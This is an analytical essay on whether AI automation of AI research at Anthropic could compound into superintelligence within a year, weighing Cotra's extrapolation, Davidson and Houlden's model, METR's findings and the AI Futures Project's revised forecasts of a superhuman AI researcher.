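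Whitfill and Wu's two results depend on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also let experiments run on less computing power. If efficiency doubles every six months, the same computers can run four times as many experiments of a given kind after a year. This helps with ideas that researchers can test on a small model. Some methods help small models but not large ones, or the reverse, and those still need tests on large models.

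Researchers can also choose their experiments better. If one in twenty currently produces a useful improvement, choosing well enough to make it one in ten would double the rate of discovery without any more compute. The gain could be at most twentyfold, if every experiment succeeded. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this skill research taste and treat it as central to their forecasts. There is little public evidence that AI has it, and models did badly on METR's tests of judgement.

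Even with enough computers, training a new model can take months. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to finish sooner. If new methods cut the computation a model needs to a third, the company can train an equally good model in one month instead of three, but that gain then doesn't produce a better model. Davidson and Houlden also ran their simulation with some software progress used to shorten training, and their overall conclusion stayed the same.

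### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra argues that if acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" of Anthropic's progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all intellectual work, within a year. The extrapolation needs four things to be true:

1. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.
2. AI must therefore be speeding up researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.
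3. As models improve, they will speed up researchers even further.
4. Nothing else holds progress back first.

Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the past year. As a simplification, if each further two years' worth takes half as long as the last, the next will take six months, the one after that three months, and the following one six weeks. The total time stays under a year, however many more follow.

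This is close to what the formula gives at Davidson and Houlden's median. With *r* at 1.2, the time per doubling halves after six doublings. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute, which combines better software with more computing power, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Two years of that growth is a hundredfold gain, or between six and seven doublings. The extrapolation is therefore a reasonable guess about a company in which AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce. In October 2026, people still chose and directed most of the work at Anthropic, so it was not such a company.

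Doubling the pace of progress a second time is harder than the first, as long as people remain involved and part of the progress comes from training compute. By Cotra's method, going from twice the old pace to four times would require speeding researchers up about 30-fold if algorithms provide two thirds of progress, and about 50-fold if they provide half. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up rose from about 4-fold in April to 12-fold in October. If they tripled again by April 2027, they would reach 36-fold, which is enough if algorithms provide two thirds of progress but not if they provide half. But the April and October estimates came from different kinds of survey, and people tend to overstate such gains.

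METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica reported, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. This is important support for Cotra's argument because METR examined Anthropic's internal data and considered the same period as the extrapolation. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR reached its conclusion. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. And the lack of an obvious bottleneck is as consistent with a modest further speed-up as with the repeated doublings that Cotra's extrapolation requires.

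The trend would weaken if part of the recent speed-up came from a change Anthropic could make only once, such as its move to large-scale reasoning training. It would also weaken if researchers ran short of compute for experiments, or if AI got better at coding without getting much better at deciding what to try. Companies or governments could also slow the research on purpose. In this argument, each gain produces the next, so a small early shortfall would delay everything after it. If each two years' worth of progress took 80% as long as the last instead of half as long, the whole sequence would take four years instead of one.

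Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, accepts much of the argument but expects it to take longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, helped change his mind. AI research also has partly checkable answers, because a training run ends in a score, but getting that score takes far more compute than checking a proof.

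### Is progress faster than in AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and soon becoming superintelligent. It forecasts that AI will take eight months to go from coding better than any person to being far better than any person at AI research, and five more months to reach superintelligence in every field.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first eight months would contain about six years of progress at recent rates, and the full 13 months about ten years, roughly nine times the recent pace in both cases. In their model, there is about a 20% chance of a burst faster than this.

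Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate from METR's figures that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI doesn't have that much effect until five months later, around spring 2027, so by this measure real progress is ahead of the scenario. But the measure is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would make progress 1.24 times as fast, and the five-month lead could shrink or disappear.

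Reaching 1.7 early also doesn't confirm the scenario's later ninefold pace. No company has reported anything close to that pace, and the scenario reaches it only after AI can do nearly all the research. Progress could still diverge from the scenario soon after 1.7.

The group has nevertheless moved its forecasts forward. It now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this it means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than the reverse. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The new forecast draws on several methods:

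| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, matched to the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research taste continue at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's usefulness to researchers keeps growing faster relative to its capability score | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on which tasks AI performs continue their trend | late 2027 |
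| Speed-ups reported by staff keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic. The full model also recently made a large error that Lifland and colleagues could not explain. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. When they also required the model to match an estimated speed-up of only 1.2 times for May, it predicted slower progress.

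The constant-rate method gives a date in 2027, so a superhuman AI researcher could arrive that soon even without any further acceleration. In that case, *r* would matter most for what happened afterwards.
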